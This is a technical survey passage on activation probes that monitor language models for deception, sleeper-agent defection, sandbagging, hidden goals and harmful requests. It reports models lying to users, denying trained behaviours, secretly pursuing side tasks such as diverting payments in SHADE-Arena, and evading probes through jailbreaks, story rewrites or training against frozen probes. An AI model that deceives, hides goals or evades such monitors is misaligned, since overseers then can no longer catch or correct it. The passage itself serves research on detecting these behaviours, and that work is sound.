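In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to sometimes give wrong answers to questions whose right answers the researchers knew. They fine-tuned each model to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". They did this for every pairing of 12 datasets with eight base models of up to 12 billion parameters, producing 96 "quirky" models.

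They then trained linear probes on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. The correct answer and the model's own answer agree in Alice's prompts, so a probe could learn to report either. In Bob's prompts they differ. The researchers measured the share of the gap that a probe recovered:

(AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap between them.

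In a harder test, the training set contained only the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, and the test set contained the hardest quarter, with Bob. The best probe had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so it recovered 75% of the gap. Results differed widely between datasets.

| Question | Rule behind Bob's answer | Gap recovered on hard questions |
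|---|---|---|
| Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | Is it east of Greenwich? | 92% |
| Is this review positive? | Does it contain a word from a list of positive words? | 92% |
| Does one sentence imply another? | Does the second sentence contain a negation? | 86% |
| Is this sum correct? | Is the first digit one too high? | 81% |
| Is this the answer to a science question? | Does it appear in the accompanying passage? | 40% |

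The choice of layer mattered a great deal. Probes on middle layers usually gave the correct answer in Bob's prompts, while probes on later layers sometimes matched the model's wrong answer. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer that achieved at least 95% of the best layer's advantage over chance on the training distribution. For example, if the best layer has an AUROC of 0.90, the chosen layer is the earliest with at least 0.88. This rule requires no labels from Bob's prompts.

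These results are good evidence that a probe can separate the answer a model has computed from the answer it outputs. They are weaker evidence about whether a probe would learn the human simulator, because the training labels were correct. Bob's rules give the wrong answer to many of the training questions, so a probe that had learned one of them would have done badly in training. In ARC's problem, the labels would contain the labeller's mistakes, so a probe that predicted the labeller's answers would do well in training.

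Mallen and colleagues trained some probes on Bob's mistaken labels. When they applied these probes to Alice's prompts, where the model answers correctly, the probes did not follow the model's output. They had apparently learned Bob's rules, as one would expect of probes trained on labels from someone with a consistent blind spot.

Fine-tuning may also have made the truth easier to find, since the researchers trained every model to give correct answers for Alice. The fine-tuning method had some effect too, as the best probe recovered 76% of the gap when they trained only small add-on weights and 69% when they trained all the weights (both averages exclude the largest model).

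Being able to use unlabelled data did not help the unsupervised methods. CCS recovered 54% of the gap when it used only Alice's easy questions and 15% when it used all the data, including Bob's. CCS was also sensitive to wording. When the prompt templates were varied on Mistral 7B, one of the models, the share of the gap CCS recovered fell from 67% to about zero, while logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%.

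An overseer who only needs to know when to distrust the model may not need to know the correct answer. Mallen and colleagues collected the probes' scores at every layer for Alice's easy questions, then measured how far a new question's scores were from that pattern. This distance distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of up to 0.95, and the method needed no examples of untruthful answers. Because it detects unusual activations, harmless but unfamiliar questions could also trigger it.

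### Sleeper agents and prominent features

Training and use differed more for Anthropic's defection probes, described earlier, because their training texts mentioned neither the trigger nor the insecure code. The probes also used only the prompt, so they predicted defection before the model had written any code. Several differently worded questions gave an AUROC above 99%, and the method also worked on models built from other base models and on another bad behaviour, insulting the user.

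Further tests showed that the probe had detected something close to whether the model was about to insert a vulnerability. On Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, the probe did not separate prompts dated 2023 from prompts dated 2024, so it was not simply detecting the date. On the sleeper agent, it separated coding questions by date but not other questions, which the model would have answered normally in either year.

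However, the training texts did not have to be about danger. Probes trained on contrast pairs in which one answer was obviously false reached an AUROC of up to 98.7%. In the middle layers, the direction along which activations for coding questions varied most already appeared to represent the trigger. Farquhar and colleagues had found that unsupervised methods pick up the most prominent feature, and in these models that feature happened to be the one the researchers wanted to detect.

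The researchers warned that this prominence might be an artefact. They also wrote that their models provide little information about how deception would look inside a model that developed it without being trained to, and that they did not know whether such probes would work on that kind of model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) gives some reason for caution, since probes trained on simple honesty data gave a useful signal on one model trained to underperform but failed on another.

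### Truth and what the user believes

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether a probe for truth still works when the truth conflicts with what a user believes. They trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B with true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four.

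They then built a dataset of sycophantic lies, in which a model gives up its own answer to please the user. The model first answered a science or mathematics question without context. It then answered again after reading a biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. The researchers counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. For comparison, they used a case with the same question and biography but a different preferred answer, where the model kept its original answer.

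The probes for factual truth almost completely failed to detect these lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. However, some of the "lies" may have been changes of mind, since a mathematician's disagreement is a reason to reconsider, and a truth probe should not flag an answer the model has come to believe.

Another dataset separated truth from what the user expected. The prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the user expected false statements, and Ying and colleagues labelled the true ones as lies. A probe that tracked only factual truth would therefore have an AUROC near 0, and one that tracked only the user's expectations would have an AUROC near 1. The probes were again close to chance, so they had learned neither feature cleanly.

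When the researchers trained a probe on all the datasets together, it did well on each of them. So a single direction can cover both sycophantic lies and ordinary falsehoods, but training a probe only on ordinary falsehoods does not produce that direction. Yoo and Skapars found much the same with role-play and insider trading.

Unlike most lies, sycophantic ones can be labeled by a builder who doesn't know the right answer. The builder compares the model's answer before the user states an opinion with its answer afterward, so the method could supply counterexamples even on questions that no person can answer. It assumes that the first answer was honest, which is reasonable for a model that flatters its users but not for one that misleads them whether or not they state an opinion.

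Ying and colleagues could predict almost exactly which probes would transfer. For a probe w_A trained on one dataset and a probe w_B trained on the test dataset, they computed

(w_A · Σw_B) / √((w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B))

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much they vary in each direction. Suppose the activations have variance 100 in their first number and 1 in their second, with no correlation between the two, and the probes are (1, 3) and (1, −3). The ordinary cosine similarity, which ignores the data, is −0.8, so the probes appear to be nearly opposite. The formula gives 91/109, or 0.83, because nearly all the variation is in the first number, where the probes agree.

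This measure explained 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. That is partly expected, because the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If w_B is almost always right, a probe whose scores closely follow w_B's will usually be right too. Calculating the measure requires w_B, and therefore labels from the test dataset, so an overseer cannot use it to predict how well a probe will do on cases nobody can label.

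Further training of the monitored model can make transfer worse. Probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 on the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 0.62 on the chat version. A builder who tests a probe before a model's final training should therefore test it again afterwards.

### Text the model did not write

Many of the training examples in this section are off-policy, meaning that a person or another model wrote them. On-policy text comes from the monitored model. A model can process a false statement without intending to deceive, so a probe trained on off-policy statements may learn to detect falsehood in whatever the model reads. The overseer wants to detect when the model says something it believes to be false.

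Ying and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write most of their factual statements, then tested the probes on Llama's own responses in three settings: insider trading, deliberate underperformance and role-play. They cite Goldowsky-Dill et al. (2025) as earlier evidence that truth probes can transfer to this kind of strategic deception. Ying and colleagues' probes transferred better to some settings than to others. The tests changed both the subject and the author of the text, so they cannot show how much of the difference came from using off-policy training data, meaning text Llama did not write.

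The instructions used to create the training data can matter more than anything else about a probe. A common method uses a set of simple statements with a pair of instructions, one to be honest and one to lie. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in probe performance. They conclude that such pairs teach the probe to detect an intention to deceive, and that the content of the statements matters less.

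The researchers also compared one probe for all kinds of deception with a separate probe for each kind. The best universal probe improved AUROC by 0.032, and picking the best probe for each kind improved it by 0.108. The larger gain is an upper limit, because they picked the probes after seeing the test results. Experiments on synthetic data suggested that a builder could get this larger gain by choosing probes in advance, but only if they knew which kind of deception to expect.

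## Linear probes compared with larger ones

Nearly all the probes that failed in the last two sections were linear, so their failures don't show whether larger probes would have done better. If low capacity helps a probe handle new kinds of data, larger probes should do better than linear ones on held-out examples similar to their training data, and worse on data of a different kind. Direct comparisons sometimes show this pattern, but larger probes more often match or beat linear ones on new kinds of data. Part of their advantage comes from using more of the model's activations rather than from having more parameters.

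### Two ways to enlarge a probe

Builders can add parameters (adjustable numbers) to a probe, for example by putting a small neural network between the activation and the score. They can also have the probe read more tokens or layers. They often do both at once, so it is hard to tell which change helped.

Pooling can change a probe a great deal while adding few parameters or none. Unlike mean pooling, softmax pooling gives more weight to tokens with high scores, and this takes no extra parameters. An attention probe learns a second list of weights, q, which determines how much each token counts:

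score = Σⱼ aⱼ (v·hⱼ), where aⱼ = exp(q·hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q·hₖ)

Here hⱼ is the activation at token j, and v scores each token as w does in a linear probe. If activations have 5,000 entries, an attention probe has about 10,000 parameters, compared with 5,000 for a linear probe.

In the earlier example, 20 harmful tokens in a 2,000-token prompt score +3 and the rest score −1, so the mean is −0.96. If q·h is higher by 5 on the harmful tokens, each of them counts e⁵ ≈ 148 times as much as a harmless one. Together they get 60% of the weight, and the prompt scores 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 1 = 1.4. If the same 20 tokens are hidden in a prompt of 200,000, their share of the weight falls to 1.5% and the score to −0.94. Using the highest token score instead gives 3 at any length, but a long harmless prompt has many more chances to contain a token that scores high by accident.

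*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compared four probe designs that differ in both parameters and input. All four use the same six layers of the monitored model.

- The linear ensemble fits a separate linear probe to one token's activation at each layer and averages the results.
- The small-network ensemble does the same, but each probe has a hidden layer of 256 units.
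- The covariance probe reads every token in the final exchange between user and model. It compresses the six layers at each token into 64 numbers, then scores the averages of these numbers and how they vary together across tokens.
- The axial probe reads the same tokens and layers with a small transformer, which passes information first between tokens and then between layers.

### When prompts get longer

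McKenzie and colleagues compared six probes for detecting high-stakes conversations, each with a different way of pooling token scores. All six read one layer and were trained on the same synthetic conversations. Attention, softmax and mean pooling did best on the outside datasets and performed similarly. Attention had the highest average on the development data, and softmax was slightly ahead on the test data. The attention probe's second list of weights therefore neither visibly hurt nor greatly improved its performance when the data changed.

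In the same study, McKenzie and colleagues also fine-tuned entire language models on the synthetic conversations, adjusting billions of weights. A fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B had a higher average AUROC on the outside datasets than the probes, while a fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B had a lower one. These classifiers started from different models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of capacity, but it gives no evidence that a classifier with more adjustable weights must transfer worse.

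Pooling made much more difference in a study by Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the probes on short prompts and tested them on very long ones, which they made by surrounding a request with code from public repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the table, "overall error" is a weighted average over nine test sets in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

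| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Attention within short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
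| Gemini 2.5 Flash, given instructions | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The two linear probes are trained the same way and differ only in how they combine token scores and in their thresholds. Changing the combination rule cut the share of long attacks missed from 99.1% to 1.7% without adding a parameter. It also caused many false alarms, including on 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity.

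Adding parameters did not solve the length problem. The attention probe first passes each activation through a small network, which gives it far more capacity than a linear probe, but it still missed 87.9% of the long attacks, probably because of the dilution shown in the example above. The windowed version computes an attention-weighted average within each run of ten tokens and uses the highest average, which limits dilution and reduces the influence of single tokens. An automated search through about 2,500 designs found similar rules based on maximum scores and had an overall error of 2.5%.

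Training on long prompts worked about as well as changing the probe's design, but it made training 22 times more expensive. The plain attention probe could evidently handle long prompts but had not been trained on any. A builder who cannot afford the extra training has to change the pooling rule instead.

Deliberate evasion remained a problem for every design. The mean-pooled linear probe missed 70% of attacks disguised with known jailbreaks, while the attention probe and the windowed probe each missed 2.4%. But when Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories, the windowed probe missed 42%.

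### Pairing probes with language models

A probe doesn't have to classify every case correctly if a second monitor checks the uncertain ones. Kramár and colleagues relied on the probe when its score was clearly high or low, and sent the rest of the prompts to a language model. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than either the probe or Flash alone. With other thresholds, the combination still had a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars overlap widely, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

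McKenzie and colleagues took the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median, had a language model score them too, and averaged the two scores. This helped even when the second monitor was a fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, which on its own did worse than the probe, so the two monitors must have made partly different mistakes. An overseer who can run a second monitor on uncertain cases may gain less from a larger probe than these comparisons of stand-alone probes suggest.

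### The FIBS comparison

The FIBS dataset contains 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, which differ in topic or format. Each transcript has a label for whether the assistant's final reply states something the assistant has good reason to believe is false. Most of the transcripts are existing conversations to which Hollinsworth and colleagues added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply. The assistant may have answered honestly or dishonestly in the original conversation, and the added reply may tell the truth or lie about that. Almost all of the text is off-policy, meaning that the models they probed did not generate it.

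They tested the probes on SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which an AI agent carries out an ordinary task and, in half the runs, secretly works on a second one. In one scenario, the agent pays a user's friends for a holiday and also sends money to an account the user never mentioned. After each step, they inserted the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and ran the model once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". They scored the step by the difference between the probe's outputs for the two answers. They labelled steps from the start of the secret task onwards as positive and all others as negative.

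The largest differences between designs appeared on Kimi K3.

| Probe on Kimi K3 | Tokens read | Parameters | AUROC, held-out FIBS examples | AUROC, SHADE-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | One | 43,014 | 0.923 | 0.89 |
| Small-network ensemble | One | 11,013,126 | 0.917 | 0.94 |
| Covariance | Final exchange | 5,538,177 | above 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Axial | Final exchange | 8,134,401 | above 0.99 | 0.98 |

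(For the two ensembles, the held-out figure is the average of the six single-layer probes.)

The small-network ensemble has the most parameters but did worse on SHADE-Arena than both probes that read more tokens, which suggests that the wider input mattered more than the number of parameters. The comparison is not perfectly fair, because the researchers chose the training settings using another model, Qwen3.5-397B. With the best settings for Kimi K3, the small networks' held-out AUROC would have been 0.946. The wide-input probes also did better on a second benchmark, BashArena, where they scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on Kimi K3 and the other two scored between 0.73 and 0.85, depending on the question.

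On the other larger models, all four designs scored within 0.05 of one another on SHADE-Arena. The gap was wider on held-out FIBS examples. On Qwen3.5-397B, for example, the single-layer linear probes averaged 0.925 and the axial probe reached 0.998. The larger probes therefore lost much of their advantage when the data changed, which partly fits the case for simple probes. That case also predicts that larger probes would do worse than linear ones, but on this measure they mostly did not.

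It did better at a strict threshold. The next table shows the share of secret-task steps each probe caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Probe | Nemotron-3 Nano | Nemotron-3 Super | Nemotron-3 Ultra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | 18.7% | 16.1% | 45.6% | 16.4% |
| Small-network ensemble | 23.2% | 28.6% | 39.2% | 30.5% |
| Covariance | 3.2% | 32.9% | 29.1% | 64.5% |
| Axial | 9.0% | 38.6% | 29.9% | 61.2% |

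On Nemotron-3 Ultra, the linear ensemble caught the most and the wide-input probes caught the least, although both had done better on held-out FIBS examples. On Kimi K3, the order was almost the reverse. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested whether the models differed because Kimi K3 keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation and Nemotron normally drops it. Keeping the reasoning did not give the wide-input probes an advantage on Nemotron, so the difference remains unexplained.

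The SHADE-Arena scores should also be compared with a baseline higher than 0.5. In the runs with a secret task, the system prompt included an instruction to pursue it, and the probes read activations that came after this instruction. A probe that detected only the instruction would perfectly separate secret-task steps from steps in honest runs, but would do no better than chance at separating them from earlier steps in the same runs. On Kimi K3, the negatives were 9,482 steps from honest runs and 3,915 earlier steps from secret-task runs, so such a probe would have an AUROC of (9,482 + ½ × 3,915) / 13,397 = 0.85. The linear ensemble's 0.89 is only slightly better than that, while a score of 0.98 requires detecting something about the steps themselves.

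Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared the probes with language models that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning or system prompt. On Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, and the best of these text monitors had 0.977. The probe may have done better partly because the monitors had no access to the instruction.

### Underfitting

The drawback of low capacity is underfitting, in which a probe cannot fit even its training data because no weighted sum of the activations gives the right labels. The FIBS transcripts are a natural example. Let t be +1 if the assistant's first answer was accurate and −1 if it was not, and let r be +1 if the assistant then claims to have been accurate and −1 if it admits that it was not. The final reply is false whenever t and r differ.

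| First answer | Reply to "Did you answer accurately?" | t | r | Final reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Yes | +1 | +1 | True |
| Accurate | No | +1 | −1 | False |
| Inaccurate | Yes | −1 | +1 | False |
| Inaccurate | No | −1 | −1 | True |

This is one of the two labellings of a square's corners that, as explained earlier, no line can separate, so a linear probe fails if the activation contains only t and r. Comparing the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No" does not help either. The score is at + cr + b for some constants a, b and c, so the difference between the two scores is 2c whether "Yes" is true or false. A network with two hidden units can compute 1 − |t + r|, which is +1 for false replies and −1 for true ones.

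A linear probe can succeed only if the model has already combined t and r into something like "this reply is false" and stored the result along a direction. A neural network probe can combine t and r itself. An overseer who only wants to catch false replies may not care whether the model or the probe combined them, as long as the probe still works on new data.

The linear probes in this study fit their data poorly. On Qwen3.5-397B, their average loss on held-out examples was 0.339, compared with 0.241 for the small networks and 0.049 for the axial probe. Guessing gives 0.69. Overfitting can't explain the difference, because the training loss was also high, reaching 0.51 at one of the layers that the two ensembles used. But some of the difference may come from how the researchers trained the linear probes. The loss fell from 0.620 to 0.339 as they raised the learning rate, and the highest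 rate they tried gave the best result. Fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, so better optimisation should have lowered the loss further.

On narrower tasks, a linear probe often has enough capacity. Natarajan and colleagues trained linear probes on each of ten deception datasets, and on nine of them the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on held-out examples. Their probes described earlier, which were trained on simple statements with honest and deceptive instructions, did much worse on the same datasets. With the standard instructions, these probes averaged 0.689. The best universal probe raised the average to only 0.721, and using the best probe for each dataset raised it to only 0.797.

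The low average came from training examples that led to the wrong direction, not from underfitting, since a linear probe could separate nearly every dataset almost perfectly. The effect was greatest on a dataset in which models lie under pressure about facts they know. There the standard probe had an AUROC of 0.374, worse than guessing, while a probe trained with instructions about lying under pressure had 0.697. Training a larger probe on the same statements would not have added information about which direction was right. But a single linear probe may underfit when it has to cover many kinds of deception at once, because deception seems to involve several directions, and one weighted sum may not fit them all.

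### Tests on hidden goals

Linear and larger probes also give different results on models with hidden goals, although capacity is only one possible reason. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained models to behave in a particular way and deny it when asked. One model assumes the user is a woman and chooses grammatical endings to match, but claims to know nothing about the user's gender. To make sure a denial was a lie, they kept only denials where the model's chain of thought showed that it knew about the behaviour.

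Their best probe reads one layer's activation at the token where the model answers yes or no to "did you lie in the last message?" Its median AUROC was 0.87 on models prompted to lie and 0.75 on models trained to lie. A probe that used the standard honest and deceptive instructions fell from 0.91 to 0.75. At its chosen threshold, the average of the shares of lies caught and honest answers passed was 52%, barely better than chance. The ranking had therefore worsened, and the best threshold had also shifted.

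The cause of the drop appears to differ between the two probes. Cooney and colleagues also tested prompted versions of the models with a secret belief about gender. The probe that used a question about lying still had an AUROC of at least 0.90 on these versions, so its later failure probably came from the extra training rather than from the subject. The other probe did badly on the prompted versions too.

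Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results on seven of these models. Under conditions close to those of the original test, their axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75. Several things had changed at once:

- **Capacity and input.** The axial probe reads six layers and many tokens. Single-layer linear probes trained on the same FIBS data had medians between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer. Changing the design therefore accounts for about 0.09 of the 0.19 difference at the best layer, and for all of it at the worst.
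- **Training data.** Cooney and colleagues trained on answers about which country a city is in, whereas FIBS has 28 families of transcripts. Data and the other remaining differences account for at most about 0.11 together, and nobody has separated them.
- **Questioning.** Only Cooney and colleagues added a follow-up question in this comparison, so the question cannot have given the axial probe its advantage. The source of the questions about hidden goals made little difference either, with a median of 0.93 on published questions and 0.95 on new ones.

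The base models also differed slightly, because Cooney and colleagues averaged their results over two versions of Qwen, while Hollinsworth and colleagues used only the newer one.

When Hollinsworth and colleagues added the question "Did you respond truthfully?", the advantage of the larger design almost vanished. This test covered eight models and compared lies about a model's own goal with honest denials of other goals. The median AUROC was 0.90 for the linear ensemble, 0.89 for the small networks, 0.90 for the covariance probe and 0.91 for the axial probe. The linear ensemble has about 31,000 parameters in this test, while the axial probe, a transformer, has 7.6 million. The earlier comparison used single layers and a different set of honest answers, so the gap may have narrowed partly because of the question and partly because of averaging over six layers.

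Asking the model whether it had been untruthful worked almost as well without a probe. A self-report score, based on the model's log-probabilities for admitting and denying this, had a median AUROC of 0.91. At a 2% false-positive rate, the axial probe caught a median of 40% of the lies and the self-report score caught 39%. Probes may still be safer than self-report, since a model could learn to control its answers, but this experiment does not test that.

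All four designs did worst on a model trained to underperform in mathematics, with AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.64, so extra capacity didn't help. The axial probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the model deliberately underperforming. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that without such an example, the model may not believe it has the goal of underperforming. If so, its denial of that goal was not a lie, and a probe should not have flagged it as one.

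### Readers that answer in words

The largest probes are themselves language models. One kind, the activation oracle, is trained to answer questions about another model's activations, which it receives in place of text. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave an oracle the activations from all 64 layers and asked whether the assistant had responded truthfully. Its median AUROC on the eight models was 0.94, slightly above the axial probe's 0.91. It did far better than the axial probe on the two models with beliefs about gender (0.99 and 0.98, compared with 0.81 and 0.83) but worse on a model that flatters Anthropic researchers (0.85, compared with 0.91).

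The oracle's literal answers were much less reliable than its rankings. On five of the eight models, it generally put the probability that a lie was untruthful below one half, so an overseer who relied on those answers would have accepted most of the lies. The oracle also takes far more compute to run than a probe, and the researchers warn that it may lack some of a probe's other advantages, such as being unable to collude with the model it monitors.

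Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (2026) produce descriptions instead of answers to a set question. One language model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. This provides some check on the first model, because a description that leaves out something important should produce a poor reconstruction. But the first model can still include false details. They may have little effect on the reconstruction if the rest of the description is good enough, and a language model can easily make them sound plausible. A linear probe can be wrong too, but it only gives a number, without a plausible description that makes the mistake more convincing.

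### How the best design depends on the data

The simplest designs do best when there are few training examples. In McKenzie and colleagues' experiments, mean pooling did best on small training sets, and attention and softmax pooling overtook it only with more data. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that with 3,000 training transcripts, results varied widely between random selections of transcripts, most of all for the axial probe. The quality of a transformer probe trained on that much data could therefore depend largely on luck.

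When Hollinsworth and colleagues increased the training set from 39,000 to 152,980 transcripts on three large models, average AUROC on SHADE-Arena rose for all 12 combinations of model and probe. They found no clear sign of saturation, although three of the gains were too small to distinguish from zero. The linear ensemble gained between 0.003 and 0.007, and the axial probe between 0.004 and 0.026. The small networks gained 0.175 on Kimi K3, which probably reflects unsuitable training settings more than the added data.

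Variety in the training data had a smaller effect than one might expect from the earlier failures. With 39,000 transcripts in both cases, using 28 families instead of 14 changed AUROC by at most 0.005. Variety helped more at 6,000 transcripts, mostly compared with training on a single family. A few families may already be enough to keep probes from relying on the worst shortcuts. The 28 families may also be less varied than they seem, because most FIBS families share the same format, a conversation followed by a question about it. Cooney and colleagues found that a more varied training set slightly lowered one single-layer probe's median balanced accuracy across a range of models, from 0.84 to 0.81.

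Examples from the setting where the probe will be used can be more valuable than either. McKenzie and colleagues improved their probes noticeably by adding 32 labelled conversations from the target dataset, and the synthetic data still helped when they had 256. A mean-pooled linear probe is therefore a sensible start for a builder with a few hundred examples. A design that reads several layers and many tokens is worth trying with tens of thousands, but it should still be compared with the linear probe. The wide-input designs did better on held-out FIBS examples for both Kimi K3 and Nemotron-3 Ultra, but at a strict threshold they were the right choice for only one of the two models.

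## What happens when a model is trained against a probe

The tests in the earlier sections measured how well a probe reads a fixed model. If developers train the model on the probe's score, the activations change too, which can lead to the over-optimisation described at the start. A probe that resists memorisation may then still be unreliable.

### Goodhart's law for a fixed probe

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) expresses Goodhart's law with two functions. The true objective r* scores responses by what developers want, but nobody can observe it, so training maximises a proxy r̃. Early in training, a higher r̃ tends to come with a higher r*. Strong optimisation then pushes the model towards outputs that were rare in the proxy's training data, where r̃ can rise without r* rising. A probe has the same weakness, because its builder fitted w and b to the original model's activations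 and training can move the activations away from those.

Suppose every harmful completion scores 2, every harmless one scores −2, and training penalizes scores above −1. The model could avoid the penalty by no longer writing harmful completions, or by subtracting 3w/‖w‖² from every activation, which lowers every score by 3. With the subtraction, harmful completions would score −1 and harmless ones −5. If later layers compensated for the constant shift, the text wouldn't change. The two groups would still be 4 apart, so the AUROC would remain perfect, but the original threshold would no longer separate them.

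A linear probe's low capacity does not protect it when a model is trained against the probe. If activations have 4,096 dimensions, the probe constrains them along one direction and leaves them free to vary along the other 4,095.

### Frozen and refitted probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tested whether the probe can keep up if developers refit it during training. For harmfulness, the researchers used the version of Llama 3 8B that no longer refused requests, and Mistral 7B Instruct, which has no built-in moderation. They fitted the probes to 750 harmful and 750 benign completions from BeaverTails, a public dataset. Each of the 50 training steps then went as follows:

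1. The model writes completions for eight harmful and eight benign prompts.
2. The probe scores every token of these completions, using the activations at layer 19.
3. An optimiser adjusts a small set of add-on weights in the model to reduce the loss given below.
4. In the refitted version, the probe trains further on the same 1,500 labelled completions, using activations from the updated model. In the frozen version, it stays as it was.

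The loss is

(1/T) Σₜ Σₖ max(0, 1 + zₖ(hₜ)) + β × KL

where T is the number of tokens and zₖ(hₜ) is the score that probe k gives to token t, with positive scores meaning harmful. A token that scores 2 adds 3 to the sum, one that scores −0.5 adds 0.5, and one that scores −1 or less adds nothing. This margin of 1 pushes activations slightly past the boundary and then leaves them alone. The KL term measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have drifted from those of the original model on ordinary, harmless exchanges. It protects the model's general abilities, and β sets its strength (4 for Llama and 16 for Mistral).

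The researchers compared a single linear probe with a set of 16 non-linear ones, which pass the activation through a small neural network layer before classifying it. A token counts as harmless only if all 16 classify it as harmless. They also tried a third schedule, in which they replaced the probe after every step with a new one fitted from scratch. The table shows how harmful the answers to 40 new requests were, on a scale from 0 to 1.

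| Trained against | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| One linear probe, frozen | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| 16 non-linear probes, frozen | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| One linear probe, refitted | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| 16 non-linear probes, refitted | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| One linear probe, new each step | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 16 non-linear probes, new each step | 0.05 | 0.22 |

When the probes were frozen, the probe part of the loss fell to zero, but the models still complied with most harmful requests. The activations of harmful and benign completions had moved across the boundary together and were still separable, much as in the example above. Refitting the probe after each step puts the boundary back between the two classes, so shifting both together does not lower the probe loss. The refitted linear probe's direction rotated by up to about 90° during training.

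Refitting the probes mattered far more than their number or type. The study found that non-linear probes did somewhat better at the checkpoints it selected, but the table shows them ahead on Llama under one schedule and behind under another. The frozen probes failed even with extra capacity.

Models may learn to evade linear probes more easily under other kinds of training. Wehner and Fritz's *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) cites work by Gupta and Jenner on reinforcement learning, in which models learned to evade standard linear probes but not attention or max-pooling probes. Reinforcement learning rewards or penalises whole outputs, whereas the 2026 study calculated directly how each weight in the model affected the probe's score. Nobody has compared the same probes under both methods.

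The lower harmfulness scores also make the answers look better than they were. At the selected checkpoints with refitted probes, at most 1% of responses were explicit refusals. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, the trained Llama model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". A large share of responses, particularly from Mistral, was broken text. The probe penalised harmful activations but gave the model no example of a good answer.

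The improvement also didn't last. After the Llama model trained against 16 refitted probes was fine-tuned on 400 harmless conversations, its harmfulness rose from 0.09 to 0.83. The standard Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had ordinary safety training, stayed at 0.12 after the same fine-tuning. However, an attack that removes the directions responsible for refusal hardly affected models trained against refitted probes, probably because they rarely refused even before the attack.

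The results on honesty were cleaner. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B for 30 steps against refitted probes on 16 layers, using examples in which a model was instructed to deceive. They measured how often its answers under pressure were consistent with what it said without pressure. This share rose from 47% to 63% with one linear probe per layer, 70% with 16 non-linear probes and 75% with 16 linear ones, and the responses stayed coherent. The researchers chose the best checkpoint using the same 100 test prompts, so these figures are somewhat optimistic. With so few prompts, each figure has a standard error of four or five percentage points, so the ranking of the three designs is uncertain.

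### Reading the property after training

The researchers also found that a linear probe fitted from scratch could still detect the property in the trained models. The table gives the AUROC at the best layer on held-out examples.

| Model and property | Original model | After one refitted linear probe | After 16 refitted non-linear probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
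| Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-14B, dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The result is evidence against the concern that training on a probe makes a model impossible to probe. That could have happened, since *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes a failure called representation collapse, in which even newly trained probes lose accuracy because the information they need is gone.

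However, a fresh probe did just as well on models trained against a frozen linear probe, with an AUROC of 0.88 on Mistral and 0.90 on Llama, although those models still complied with harmful requests. A high score therefore shows that the model still represents the difference between harmful and harmless text, not that the training worked.

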